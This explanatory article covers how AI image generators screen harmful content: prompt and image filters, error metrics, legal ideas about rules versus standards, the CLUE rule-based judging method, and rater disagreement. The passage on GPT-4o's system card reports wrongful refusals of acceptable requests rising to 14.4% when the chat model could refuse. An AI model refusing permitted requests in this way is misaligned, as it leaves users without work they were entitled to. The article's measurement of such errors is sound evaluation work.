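# Filtering harmful content in AI-generated images: keyword rules, learned classifiers and how to judge them

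## How generated images are screened and how errors are counted

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into one or more images. OpenAI, Google and other companies run such generators as services and publish a policy for each one that states what the service allows and blocks. Blocked content typically includes sexual images, hate, gore and fake pictures of real people.

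Requests arrive much faster than people could read them, so the companies enforce the policy with filters, which are automatic checks that allow or block a request or an image. Some filters are lists of forbidden words or other fixed rules, and others are models that learned from examples to recognize harmful text or pictures. All filters make mistakes, and how reliable a filter is depends on which mistakes it makes, how often, and on what kind of picture.

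### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks for "a wounded knight in the snow, oil painting". A filter can check the prompt before the generator starts or the picture after the generator finishes.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of the company's 2026 image generators, describes checks in both places. Before the request reaches the generator, a large language model compares it with the policy, and the service refuses it if it conflicts with the policy. A separate monitoring model then checks the text and any picture the user has uploaded for editing. The generator draws the knight only after these checks. The monitor also checks the finished image, and if it finds a violation, the user never sees the image.

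Checking the prompt takes less compute than checking the image, because the system doesn't generate an image for a request it blocks at that stage. But the generator may produce a bloodier image than the user asked for, so the second check examines the image itself.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much each check contributes. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out forbidden images, generated 3,112 pictures and had an automated grader judge them, taking the consensus of ten judgements. The grader found 685 violations. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529. Most of the catches overlapped, but the prompt check alone caught 60 bad pictures, and 27 got past both checks. (The grader is itself a model, so the counts show how well the filters agree with a slower and more careful machine. People might have drawn the line elsewhere.)

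Some rules check both the prompt and the generated image, while others check only one. Google Cloud's table of safety categories for Gemini image generation lists checks on both for hate, sexual content and violence. It lists only a prompt check for vulgar language and personal information. Faces have only an image check, which matters when a developer has switched off pictures of people.

A request can also fail without any filter acting. Google Cloud distinguishes a block by a safety filter from a refusal by the generator itself, which usually returns text saying it can't make unsafe images. Some blocks are easy to overlook. In an example from Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a developer requests four images and the filter removes two. By default, the response contains the other two and doesn't mention the removal.

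### What the filters are made of

A keyword filter blocks text that contains a word or phrase on a list. If "wounded" is on the list, the filter blocks a request for a wounded knight and also one for a nurse bandaging a wounded hand. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a keyword filter for a video generator. It first reduces each word to its dictionary form, so a list containing "corpse" also catches "corpses", and it rejects the whole prompt if any word matches.

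A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text or image is to be harmful. People (or other models) label thousands of prompts as harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit those labels, so nobody has to write a rule for each case. The classifier might score the prompt about the knight at 0.15 and a request for a close-up of a severed limb at 0.97.

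Many learned classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar meanings lie close together. "A puppy on a lawn" and "a small dog in the grass" share almost no words, but their embeddings are close together and far from that of "a tax form". This lets a classifier handle phrases that never occurred in its training examples. NVIDIA applies the same method to images. Its output filter computes an embedding for every frame of a finished video, a small neural network classifies each embedding as safe or unsafe, and the filter blocks the video if any frame is unsafe.

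A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. A service could give it the finished painting, a paragraph of policy and the question "Does this picture show gore, as defined above?" The model might output, "No. The knight's arm is in a bandage and there is no open wound." OpenAI's monitor is a model of this kind. The distinction between these models and learned classifiers is a bit blurry, because vision-language models are also trained on examples and a service can reduce their answers to yes or no. The practical difference is that the policy can be part of the input, so a company can change its wording without collecting new labels.

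Services have combined these parts for years. The Decoder reported that DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI generator, used blocklists, automatic prompt rewriting and a classifier on the output.

### Counting the errors

A filter that can only block or allow items can make two kinds of error. It can block a harmless item, which is called a false positive, or allow a harmful one, which is called a false negative or a miss.

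Take 1,000 images, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 80 of the harmful ones and also blocks 40 harmless ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 (false positives) | 860 | 900 |

The usual measures all come out of this table:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the filter catches: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
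- **Precision** is the share of blocked items that are in fact harmful: 80 out of 120, or 67%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks: 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 1: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 40 wrongly blocked pictures, but they divide by different totals. The false positive rate of 4.4% matters to someone who only makes harmless images, since it is the chance that the filter blocks a given picture. A moderator reviewing the blocked images is more concerned with precision, because a third of those images shouldn't have been blocked.

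F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with a recall of 100% and a precision of 10% gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. F1 also doesn't count the 860 harmless images that the filter correctly allowed.

Accuracy, the share of all images that the filter classifies correctly, is misleading when harmful images are rare. The filter in the example is 94% accurate, but a filter that blocks nothing would be 90% accurate. The rarer the harm, the higher the score for blocking nothing. Google's Machine Learning Crash Course gives the example of a class that makes up 1% of the data, where a model that never predicts that class is 99% accurate but useless. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all images that are harmful before filtering, so the 67% holds only where one image in ten is harmful.

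A learned classifier scores each image and blocks those that score above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.51 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the second. Image services work the same way. Google Cloud blocks Imagen's output when the confidence score for certain categories is too high, and customers can ask for a different threshold.

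Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the filter from the example, and the other two rows show what the same classifier might do at a higher and a lower threshold (the counts are invented).

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 65 | 14 | 65% | 82% | 1.6% | 0.73 |
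| As in the example | 80 | 40 | 80% | 67% | 4.4% | 0.73 |
| Lower | 95 | 200 | 95% | 32% | 22% | 0.48 |

The top two rows have the same F1, but one setting lets through 35 harmful images and the other 20. Choosing between them means deciding how many wrongful blocks are acceptable to prevent one miss, and that will differ between a children's drawing app and a tool for film studios.

### What "reliable" can mean

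The most common meaning is that the filter misses few violating images. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 measure this. The two checks together caught 658 of the 685 violating pictures, a recall of 96.1%. The company published no false positive rate alongside this figure, which is a gap because a filter that blocks every request has a recall of 100%.

The miss rate depends on whether one divides the misses by the number of harmful images or by all images generated. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures. In the same kind of test, only 6.7% of its images violated the policy, against 22.0% in the standard mode. The filters did worse on thinking-mode images, with a recall of 87.5%. But measured over all the images generated, the result was safe 99.2% of the time in thinking mode and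 99.1% in standard mode. These 99% figures describe the whole service rather than the filters alone, and a service can look very safe with a mediocre filter if its generator seldom makes anything harmful.

To a user with an innocent request, a filter works well if it rarely blocks wrongly. OpenAI (2025), in the addendum to its GPT-4o system card, measured both missed violations and wrongful refusals on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden images. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, the system avoided violations in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, the system avoided violations in 97.1% of cases, which cut violations by about a third, but wrongful refusals more than doubled to 14.4%. These requests were unusually awkward, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer wrongful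 refusals.

Two filters can also strike opposite balances between missing harmful images and flagging harmless ones. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared image classifiers that are now old, including Q16, a small classifier built on embeddings, and GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. On hateful images, Q16 missed 30.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Q16 had the higher F1 score, 0.533 against 0.423. The F1 scores and miss rates together imply that roughly 43% of the images Q16 flagged were hateful, compared with roughly 28% for GPT-4V. A service that cared most about avoiding misses would still have picked GPT-4V.

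Reliability can also mean judging different kinds of image equally well. GPT-4V's F1 was 0.847 on sexual images, twice its score on hateful ones, and a single average would hide this difference. Performance can also depend on an image's source. Q16's F1 on hate was 0.641 for real-world images and 0.336 for AI-generated ones. Newer systems are uneven too, but on a much smaller scale. In OpenAI's tests of its main Images 2.5 model, the share of hostile prompts that resulted in a forbidden image being shown ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for images about wrongdoing. OpenAI cautions that sample sizes differ between categories, so the exact ranking should be read cautiously.

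Another measure is how well a filter agrees with people. Every measure so far assumes that someone knows which images are harmful, but people often disagree about the same image. A filter can match one team's labels perfectly and still seem wrong to another team half the time.

A filter can be reliable in one of these ways and poor in the others. Judging a keyword filter, a set of fixed rules or a learned classifier therefore means asking in which ways it is reliable, on which images, and with what trade-offs.

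### Harmful is a different question from AI-made

Another kind of image classifier tries to tell whether a picture came from an AI system. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this synthetic content detection in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). It adds that much synthetic content is not inherently harmful and that authentic content can do harm.

All of an image generator's output is AI-made, so a perfect AI-image detector would flag every picture, including both the wounded knight and the puppy on the lawn. It would not help in choosing which to block.

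Qu and colleagues searched a gallery of AI-generated pictures and a large collection of web images using words that suggested unsafe content, then labelled the results. Of the AI-generated images, 2,870 were safe and 2,216 unsafe. Of the real-world images, 3,228 were safe and 1,832 unsafe. The search words skew these proportions, but both sources contained many safe and many unsafe images.

AI-image detection also has its own error rates. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and on 638 genuine photographs. The best detector overall, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images (its recall) and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs (its false positive rate). Because these figures measure detection of AI origin, the 60% doesn't show how well the same model would spot gore. Yu and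 colleagues also note that a genuine photograph with the wrong date attached can support a false story.

OpenAI adds origin data and an invisible watermark to pictures from Images 2.5 so that people can later check where an image came from. It uses separate policy checks to decide whether to block a picture.

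## Writing down what counts as harmful

The worked example assumed that 100 of the 1,000 images were already known to be harmful. A company that runs an image generator has to decide for itself which images count as harmful, and it has to write down its criteria so that its reviewers and vision-language models can apply them. The words "harmful", "offensive" and "sexual" are poor instructions for this purpose.

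Harmful content is hard to define partly because harmful images have no visible feature in common. A severed limb, a flag with a hate symbol and a convincing fake photograph of a mayor taking a bribe can all do harm, but no shape, colour or object appears in all three. Even for sexual content, bare skin is an unreliable sign, because an anatomy diagram can show it and a picture of a fully dressed couple can be sexual.

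Whether an image is harmful also depends on its purpose and audience. The same photograph of an open wound suits a first-aid course but not a drawing app for six-year-olds. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's first detailed moderation rules, had this problem with art. He concluded that nothing in the pixels makes a picture art, and that people only ask whether a picture is art when it would otherwise break a rule, such as one on nudity.

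There are also borderline cases. One could line up pictures ranging from swimwear catalogue photos to hard-core pornography so that each differs only slightly from the next, and nobody could point to the one where "sexual" begins.

### One judge and one film

American courts had the same difficulty with obscenity. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court found that the French film *Les Amants* wasn't obscene, after Ohio had charged Nico Jacobellis for showing it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Court had earlier faced the task of "trying to define what may be indefinable". He thought that criminal law could reach only hard-core pornography, but he declined to define it and wrote, "I know it when I see it."

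Stewart's remark describes an ordinary skill. People recognize sarcasm without being able to define it, and a learned classifier also works from examples without a definition. This becomes a problem when more than one person has to judge. Nobody can check Stewart's judgement against a written standard or use it to predict his view of the next film, and a colleague who disagrees has no standard to cite.

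### Vehicles in the park

A written definition still leaves doubtful cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher Hart (1958) asked what a ban on taking vehicles into a public park covers. It covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A doubtful case shares only some features with the clear ones, so the word alone doesn't settle it and somebody has to decide.

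A ban on gore also has a core and a penumbra. A close-up of a severed limb is in the core. The penumbra might include the wounded knight, a surgical illustration and a Halloween cake shaped like a hand, with strawberry jam at the wrist.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's later book *The Concept of Law*, calls this open texture. Even a general rule that works smoothly on ordinary cases becomes uncertain in its application at some point. (The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had already argued that language in general is open-textured, though Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* warns against reading all of Waismann's concerns into Hart's.) Adding definitions reduces the uncertainty but doesn't end it, because definitions also use general words. If a policy defines gore as "visible blood from a serious wound", reviewers will argue about what counts as "serious".

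The chapter also gives a reason that has less to do with language, which is that people who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts and so haven't fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet and was thinking of cars and buses. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, somebody has to weigh quiet against the child's fun for the first time. Image generators produce unforeseen cases all the time, because people use them to make pictures that nobody has made before. For example, a policy team that has settled how to treat photographs of corpses may have no view on a wedding invitation that shows two skeletons kissing.

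A rule can also be clear and still give the wrong answer. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller objected to the idea that a word has a core of meaning that stays much the same in every context. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in the park would keep out a working military truck that some patriots wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks another of Fuller's examples makes the point better. A station bans sleeping to keep people from living there, and a passenger waiting for a late train nods off. One can quibble about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is physiologically asleep, so the rule plainly applies, even though applying it is silly. Schauer also mentions a much older case, in which a surgeon performing an emergency operation breaks a ban on drawing blood in the streets.

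Schauer points out that the truck is a puzzle only because everyone knows a truck is a vehicle before anyone explains what the rule is for. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Words therefore carry enough meaning from one situation to another for a stranger, or a filtering model, to apply someone else's rule. But a stranger who goes by the words alone will also apply the rule where it serves no purpose, as with the sleeping passenger.

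A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases its purpose gives a reason to cover. The ban on sleeping in the station is over-inclusive because it covers a tired passenger who falls asleep, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover someone who moves in with a sofa and stays awake.

### Rules, standards and orange hats

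Legal writers call "No sleeping in the station" a rule and "Don't misuse the station" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Whoever writes a rule works out its content before anyone acts, while whoever applies a standard works out its content afterwards, when judging what a person did. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards usually take more work to apply, both for the judge and for anyone who wants to know in advance what is allowed.

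*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes the choice of how detailed a rule should be from the choice of timing. A rule can be as crude as "no blood" or run to ten pages of exceptions. The crude rule is easier to apply, but it also blocks images of nurses and surgeons at work.

These costs help explain why large services tend to end up with rules. A company pays to write a policy once per revision, but it pays to apply the policy to every item. Facebook moved toward rules in moderating its users' posts. Its early guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people. Charlotte Willner, who worked there then, recalled that most of her training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down." That instruction is a standard, and the first people to apply it were similar to one another. Most of them worked in Palo Alto and resembled the American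 college students who made up much of the user base.

Then Facebook hired contractors to moderate and added teams in Dublin and Hyderabad. Dave Willner drafted about 15,000 words of rules in 2009, and by 2018 the document ran to more than eighty pages. He wanted every moderator to reach the same decision on the same post. If you ask forty students to delete racist speech, he said, they won't agree on what is racist. He compared the new rules to telling people to delete photos with orange hats in them instead of photos with ugly clothes.

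Anyone can spot an orange hat. But some orange hats are nice, and most ugly clothes aren't orange hats.

To judge whether a threat was credible, Facebook's moderators checked whether a post specified a time, a place, a method and a target, and removed it if it specified any three. Two moderators will usually count the same number of details. But the rule is under-inclusive, because a frightening post that names only a target and a method doesn't meet the test. YouTube made the opposite error in 2007, when it took down a video of a brutal beating in Egypt. It restored the video after journalists and protesters explained that a human rights activist had posted it to document police abuse, and then added another exception to its rule against violence.

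### CLUE: asking a model about one rule at a time

Rules that a contractor in another country can apply might also be clear enough for a machine. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* with a method called CLUE. The team, mostly from Meta and Rutgers University, wanted to avoid training a classifier on human labels, which are expensive and go out of date when a service changes its rules. CLUE instead asks an existing vision-language model questions based on fourteen written rules on sexual content, violence and gore.

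The first step is to rewrite the rules. A language model rates each one for objectivity on a scale from 1 to 10, and any rule below 9 goes back for revision until it reaches 9. Seven of the original fourteen fell short. Here are four of those, along with one that didn't need revising:

| Original rule forbids | Score | Rewritten rule forbids | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on a bed next to someone | 7 | Two people lying on a bed and touching | 9 |
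| Legs spread "in a suggestive way", in swimwear or underwear | 6 | Legs spread by more than 90 degrees, in swimwear or underwear | 9 |
| Bending over in a way that draws attention to the buttocks, even if clothed | 7 | Bending at the waist with the buttocks level with the torso or higher, even if clothed | 9 |
| Bloody injuries that look shocking and likely to cause imminent death | 7 | Bloody injuries severe enough to indicate imminent death | 9 |
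| Taking a shower or bath | 10 | Taking a shower or bath | 9 |

The scores are a language model's judgements, and they vary slightly. The shower rule lost a point although its wording stayed the same. The injury rule scored 9 even though applying it still requires a medical judgement from a picture. Rewriting a rule can also change what the policy forbids. For example, an image of two people lying side by side without touching broke the old bed rule but doesn't break the new one. CLUE lets people adjust numbers such as the 90 degrees, but someone has to notice when a rewrite changes what is forbidden and decide whether the company wants that change.

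To save time, CLUE next computes an embedding for the image and one for each rule, and drops any rule whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.22 or lower. For a picture of a puppy on a lawn, for example, it can skip a question about bullet wounds. In tests, this step removed 67% of the rules. When an image broke a rule, the step kept that rule 96.6% of the time. In the other 3.4% of cases, CLUE never asks the vision-language model the relevant question.

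CLUE then works through the remaining rules one by one. A language model has already split each rule into simpler conditions, called preconditions. For the original injury rule they are:

- people are visible, or animals are visible;
- the body has visible, bloody injuries;
- the injuries seem to cause imminent death.

A rule can be split into preconditions, and an image breaks the rule only if all of them hold. Splitting helps because models make mistakes with long rules. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, misjudged one example when given the whole rule but got the precondition right when given only that. InternVL2-8B, the smaller of two InternVL2 models in the main tests, was 87.4% accurate with splitting and 82.7% accurate without it.

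For each precondition the vision-language model answers yes or no. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so CLUE can read off how strongly it leans:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A cutoff of 0.5 works badly because the models are biased towards certain answers whatever the picture shows. InternVL2-76B, the largest model in the main tests, scored below 0.5 on the imminent-death question for many images that showed fatal injuries. CLUE therefore asks each question again without the image and measures how much the image changes the score. If the score without the image is s, CLUE accepts a "no" when the score with the image is below 0.7s and a "yes" when it is above 0.8 + 0.2s. For s = 0.30, those cutoffs are 0.21 and 0.86.

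Surroundings can also mislead a model. One model saw blood on the ground and on an animal's leg and reported that the animal's throat was slit. CLUE guards against this by removing the central object from the picture and asking again. It accepts the "yes" if the score with the object is more than 0.6 higher than the score without it. When neither comparison gives a clear answer, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Without these corrections to the scores, InternVL2-8B's accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 66.6%.

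At the end, CLUE labels the image safe or unsafe and lists any rules it breaks. The process took about 22 seconds per image with InternVL2-8B on one Nvidia A100 chip, and 102 seconds with InternVL2-76B on four. That is a long wait for someone requesting an image. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE's answers as labels to train a smaller, faster model.

### What the 95.9% measures

To test CLUE, Wang and colleagues generated about 700 images that broke the rules and about 700 that came close without breaking them. With InternVL2-76B, CLUE had a recall of 95.9%, an accuracy of 94.8% and an F1 of 0.949, which implies it wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the safe images. When the same model got all the rules in a single yes-or-no question, its recall was 79.7% and its accuracy 85.5%. With the three smaller models, CLUE's accuracy was between 86% and 88%.

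They also tested two wordings of one rule on 50 violating images and 50 near misses. Accuracy was 74% when the rule used the phrase "in a suggestive way" and 98% when it specified an angle above 90 degrees.

The gain is large, but these tests take their labels from the rules. Wang and colleagues generated images that broke the bed rule by starting from a prompt for two people lying on a bed and touching, which is the rule almost word for word. For the near misses, they started from people touching on grass, or lying on a bed without touching. A language model expanded these into more varied prompts, and the researchers discarded images that were poor or didn't match. The labels record whether an image breaks a rule, and nobody had to judge whether it would harm or offend anyone. A recall of 95.9% therefore means that CLUE caught 95.9% of the images that broke its own rules.

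The jump from 74% to 98% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they tested both wordings on the same 100 images. If they did, and the labels followed the angle rule, a model that called an 80-degree pose suggestive was marked wrong for a defensible answer. If they didn't, the two figures come from different tests. The near misses for the angle rule also weren't very close to the limit. Their starting prompts describe a person standing in swim trunks by a lake, one in exercise clothes on a mat with knees slightly apart, and one in casual shorts sitting cross-legged in a park. A high score on pictures like these is little evidence of how well the model would separate 85 degrees from 95.

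Another of their comparisons shows how much the rules differ from ordinary ideas of harm. They asked InternVL2-76B, without giving it the rules, whether an image showed content that wasn't appropriate for public viewing. The table gives its accuracy on images made for six of the fourteen rules.

| Images made for the rule on | Plain question | CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Two people touching on a bed | 48.8% | 98.8% |
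| Kissing with teeth exposed | 48.9% | 96.7% |
| Legs spread by more than 90 degrees | 53.0% | 98.0% |
| Taking a shower or bath | 65.0% | 98.8% |
| Partly decayed bodies | 91.3% | 87.5% |
| Injuries that indicate imminent death | 100.0% | 96.3% |

When asked the plain question, the model flagged none of the images that broke the bed rule. This scores as complete failure, but it could also be sensible not to consider pictures of people lying on a bed harmful. On fatal injuries, where the rule and common opinion largely agree, the model got every image right with the plain question and did slightly worse with CLUE, which had the harder task of also identifying the broken rule. Across all fourteen rules, CLUE did better on ten and worse on four, with its biggest gains on the top four in the table.

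So a good part of CLUE's advantage comes from enforcing bans that a model or a person wouldn't have guessed. That is useful to a company that has decided on such bans, but it isn't evidence that CLUE finds more harm.

The same caution applies to the comparison with older trained classifiers. Q16 had a recall of at most 32.0% on these images, and the safety checker in the image generator Stable Diffusion had 26.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that such classifiers don't generalize beyond the rules behind their training data. That seems right, but there is little reason to expect a classifier to detect violations of a rule it wasn't trained on, such as a ban on kissing with teeth exposed.

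### Where the errors go

A user might ask for a picture of a father lying on a bed beside his feverish daughter with a hand on her forehead. If CLUE works as designed, it blocks the picture because it shows two people touching while lying on a bed, and blocking it counts as a success in a test built from the rules.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A service receives 1,000 requests for pictures of people on beds, and 100 of the resulting images are sexual in the sense the company cares about. Two people are touching in 90 of those, but also in 300 of the 900 innocent images, which include parents with children, sleeping siblings and couples in mattress advertisements. A filter that applies the touching rule perfectly therefore catches 90 of the 100 sexual images and wrongly blocks 300 of the 900 innocent ones. A filter given only the instruction "no sexual images" catches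 80 and wrongly blocks 90.

| | Accuracy against the touching rule | Accuracy against the company's purpose | Recall against the purpose | Innocent images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that follows the touching rule | 100% | 69% | 90% | 300 of 900 |
| Filter told only "no sexual images" | not applicable | 89% | 80% | 90 of 900 |

The filter with the precise rule always applies it correctly, yet it makes 310 mistakes when judged against the company's purpose. These mistakes come from the rule rather than the classifier, so a test built from the rule doesn't reveal them. With different counts the precise rule could make fewer mistakes, and a company especially worried about misses might prefer it even with these counts. A company has to measure filters against its purpose to find out which rule serves it better.

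CLUE's rules also miss some harmful content. A pose at 85 degrees passes the angle rule no matter how suggestive it is, and none of the fourteen rules covers hate symbols or fake pictures of real people.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes this trade-off in general terms. Someone who picks a few features of the clear case and treats them as decisive gains predictability, but settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they will look like. Rules still work well, according to the chapter, where one easily identified feature nearly always outweighs the other circumstances. Its example is killing, where circumstances rarely change people's judgement, apart from a few exceptions such as self-defence. Circumstances count for much more in matters like reasonable care in traffic, so the law relies on a standard there instead.

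We can sort CLUE's rules this way. A ban on visible genitals fits a general-audience service fairly well, because the exceptions are few and familiar (medical illustration, some classical art). A ban on sexual images of children needs no exceptions. The rule against touching on a bed is weaker, because whether the image is harmful depends almost entirely on who the two people are and what else is going on. The rule against bending at the waist has the same weakness, since it covers a gardener pulling up weeds.

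### Errors that people can find and fix

The reason to write such rules anyway is that people can find their errors by reading them. Someone reading the bed rule can think of the father and daughter without a test set. The errors of a classifier given the instruction "no sexual images" are scattered over individual pictures, so people have to check a great many pictures to find them.

A written rule also gives the user something specific to dispute. If the service tells the father that the picture broke the rule about two people touching on a bed, he can answer that the rule shouldn't cover a parent with a sick child. If he is told only that a classifier scored the picture 0.83, he can say no more than that he disagrees. The company can respond to his objection by adding a precondition to the rule, such as that both people are adults, and running the new version over old images to see which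 decisions change. YouTube made a similar repair when it added an exception after the Egyptian video.

How useful this is depends on whether people can read the rules. Facebook used its internal rules for years before publishing any, and they were more detailed than the public version, so a user couldn't have contested the exact wording that decided a case. Publishing also has a drawback, because anyone who reads that the limit is 90 degrees knows that 89 is allowed. And a filter that applies a bad rule consistently will block every father who makes the same request until somebody fixes the rule, whereas an erratic filter might let some of them through.

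Repairing a rule also adds new words whose meaning is unclear in some cases. Reviewers can disagree about whether "both people are adults" is true of a drawing of someone who could be 17 or 22. An exception for parents depends on a relationship that the picture may not show. A company can at least record the purpose next to the rule ("to keep out sexual images"), so that a reviewer who sees the sleeping siblings can recognize a mistake. To learn how often such mistakes happen, the company needs people to judge a sample of pictures by the purpose alone, and those people will sometimes disagree.

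## Labelling images when people disagree

If the people who label training images mark bandaged arms as gore, the classifier learns to block pictures of nurses at work. Companies usually test the classifier on labels from the same process, so the test won't reveal the mistake. A test built from a policy's own rules has the same problem.

### How an image gets its label

A company typically writes guidelines, trains raters on examples, has several raters judge each image separately and takes the majority's answer. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, labelled 13,124 generated images this way, looking for hateful pictures that use cartoon animals to stand for groups of people. They used a definition of hate from the AI company Anthropic and trained five raters, at least two of whom judged each image. The first two raters disagreed on 521 images, about 4%, and a third rater broke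 the tie. Most disagreements came from ambiguous details, such as an animal's clothing, and rarely from explicit props such as a noose.

Other projects add raters until enough of them agree. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) did this for a question unrelated to harm: whether a picture shows two meanings of an ambiguous word. It started with three raters per image and went up to nine, but 9,496 of the 104,450 images never reached the required agreement. The raters spent an average of 3.8 seconds on each image.

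Models now do some of the labelling. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), three models label each image. If they disagree, each model is given the others' reasons and labels the image again. If they still disagree, three stronger models vote. For *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), two OpenAI models labelled each image independently, and the researchers discarded the image when the two disagreed. This gives clean labels but removes many of the borderline images that a filter will have to handle in use.

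### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters look at the same 100 images. Each marks 10 as unsafe, but they have only 5 of those in common.

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |

They agree on 90 images out of 100, which sounds good. But two people who each picked 10 images blindfolded would also agree on most of them. Both would say "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the images and "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters closed:

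kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and for graded scores. Here, inter-rater agreement means a chance-corrected measure such as these.

The same raw agreement can go with very different kappas. In one of the labelling tasks in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two raters agreed on 89.6% of images, almost the same as in the example, but their kappa was 0.719. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about 63%, because the answers were less lopsided than in the example. By contrast, Chu and colleagues' raters agreed on 96.0% of images, but nearly all the images were hateful, so chance would have produced about 91% agreement, and alpha was 0.562. For comparison, the raters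 behind UnsafeBench reached 0.47.

### DIVE: 637 raters and 1,000 difficult pictures

In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research studied how a much larger and more varied group of people judges generated images. They built the DIVE dataset from 1,000 prompt-image pairs. They classed 300 pairs as sexually explicit, 250 as violent and 450 as biased, with prompts such as "beautiful secretary" and "a group of typical scientists".

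The team recruited people in the United States and Britain in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After the team excluded careless raters, 637 remained. Each rated about 50 pairs, scoring on a five-point scale how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. On average, 32 people rated each pair.

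Their agreement was a low 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately picked pictures that people disagree about. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmless-sounding prompts that produce unsafe images. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each entry, and the team gave priority to entries that most evenly split those five and the submitter. All six had called the image unsafe in 44% of the contest's roughly 5,200 entries, but in only 5.5% of the pairs in DIVE. The study therefore doesn't show how much people agree about a service's ordinary output.

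DIVE also contains 366 pairs that only the submitter had called unsafe. (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier report on the same ratings, say in the text that all the experts called these pairs unsafe. Their own table shows that none did.)

### How much the groups differ

Women gave slightly higher scores than men for harm to themselves. The probability that a randomly chosen woman's score is higher than a randomly chosen man's is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the two ethnic groups furthest apart, the probability that the Black rater's score is higher is 0.57. For the youngest and oldest generations, it is 0.503. That last difference is statistically significant only because the sample of 32,000 responses is large enough to make tiny differences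 detectable.

People in the same group also didn't agree with one another much more than with everyone else. Agreement was 0.25 among women and 0.27 among White raters. The most cohesive group in the age and ethnicity breakdown was Black raters aged 18 to 27, whose agreement was 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with others.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed these ratings. Some raters score everything more harshly than others, and age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for only 8.9% of that variation. Adding the raters' cultural background, inferred mostly from country of birth, didn't significantly improve the prediction. So most of the difference in strictness comes from something else, perhaps temperament or personal history.

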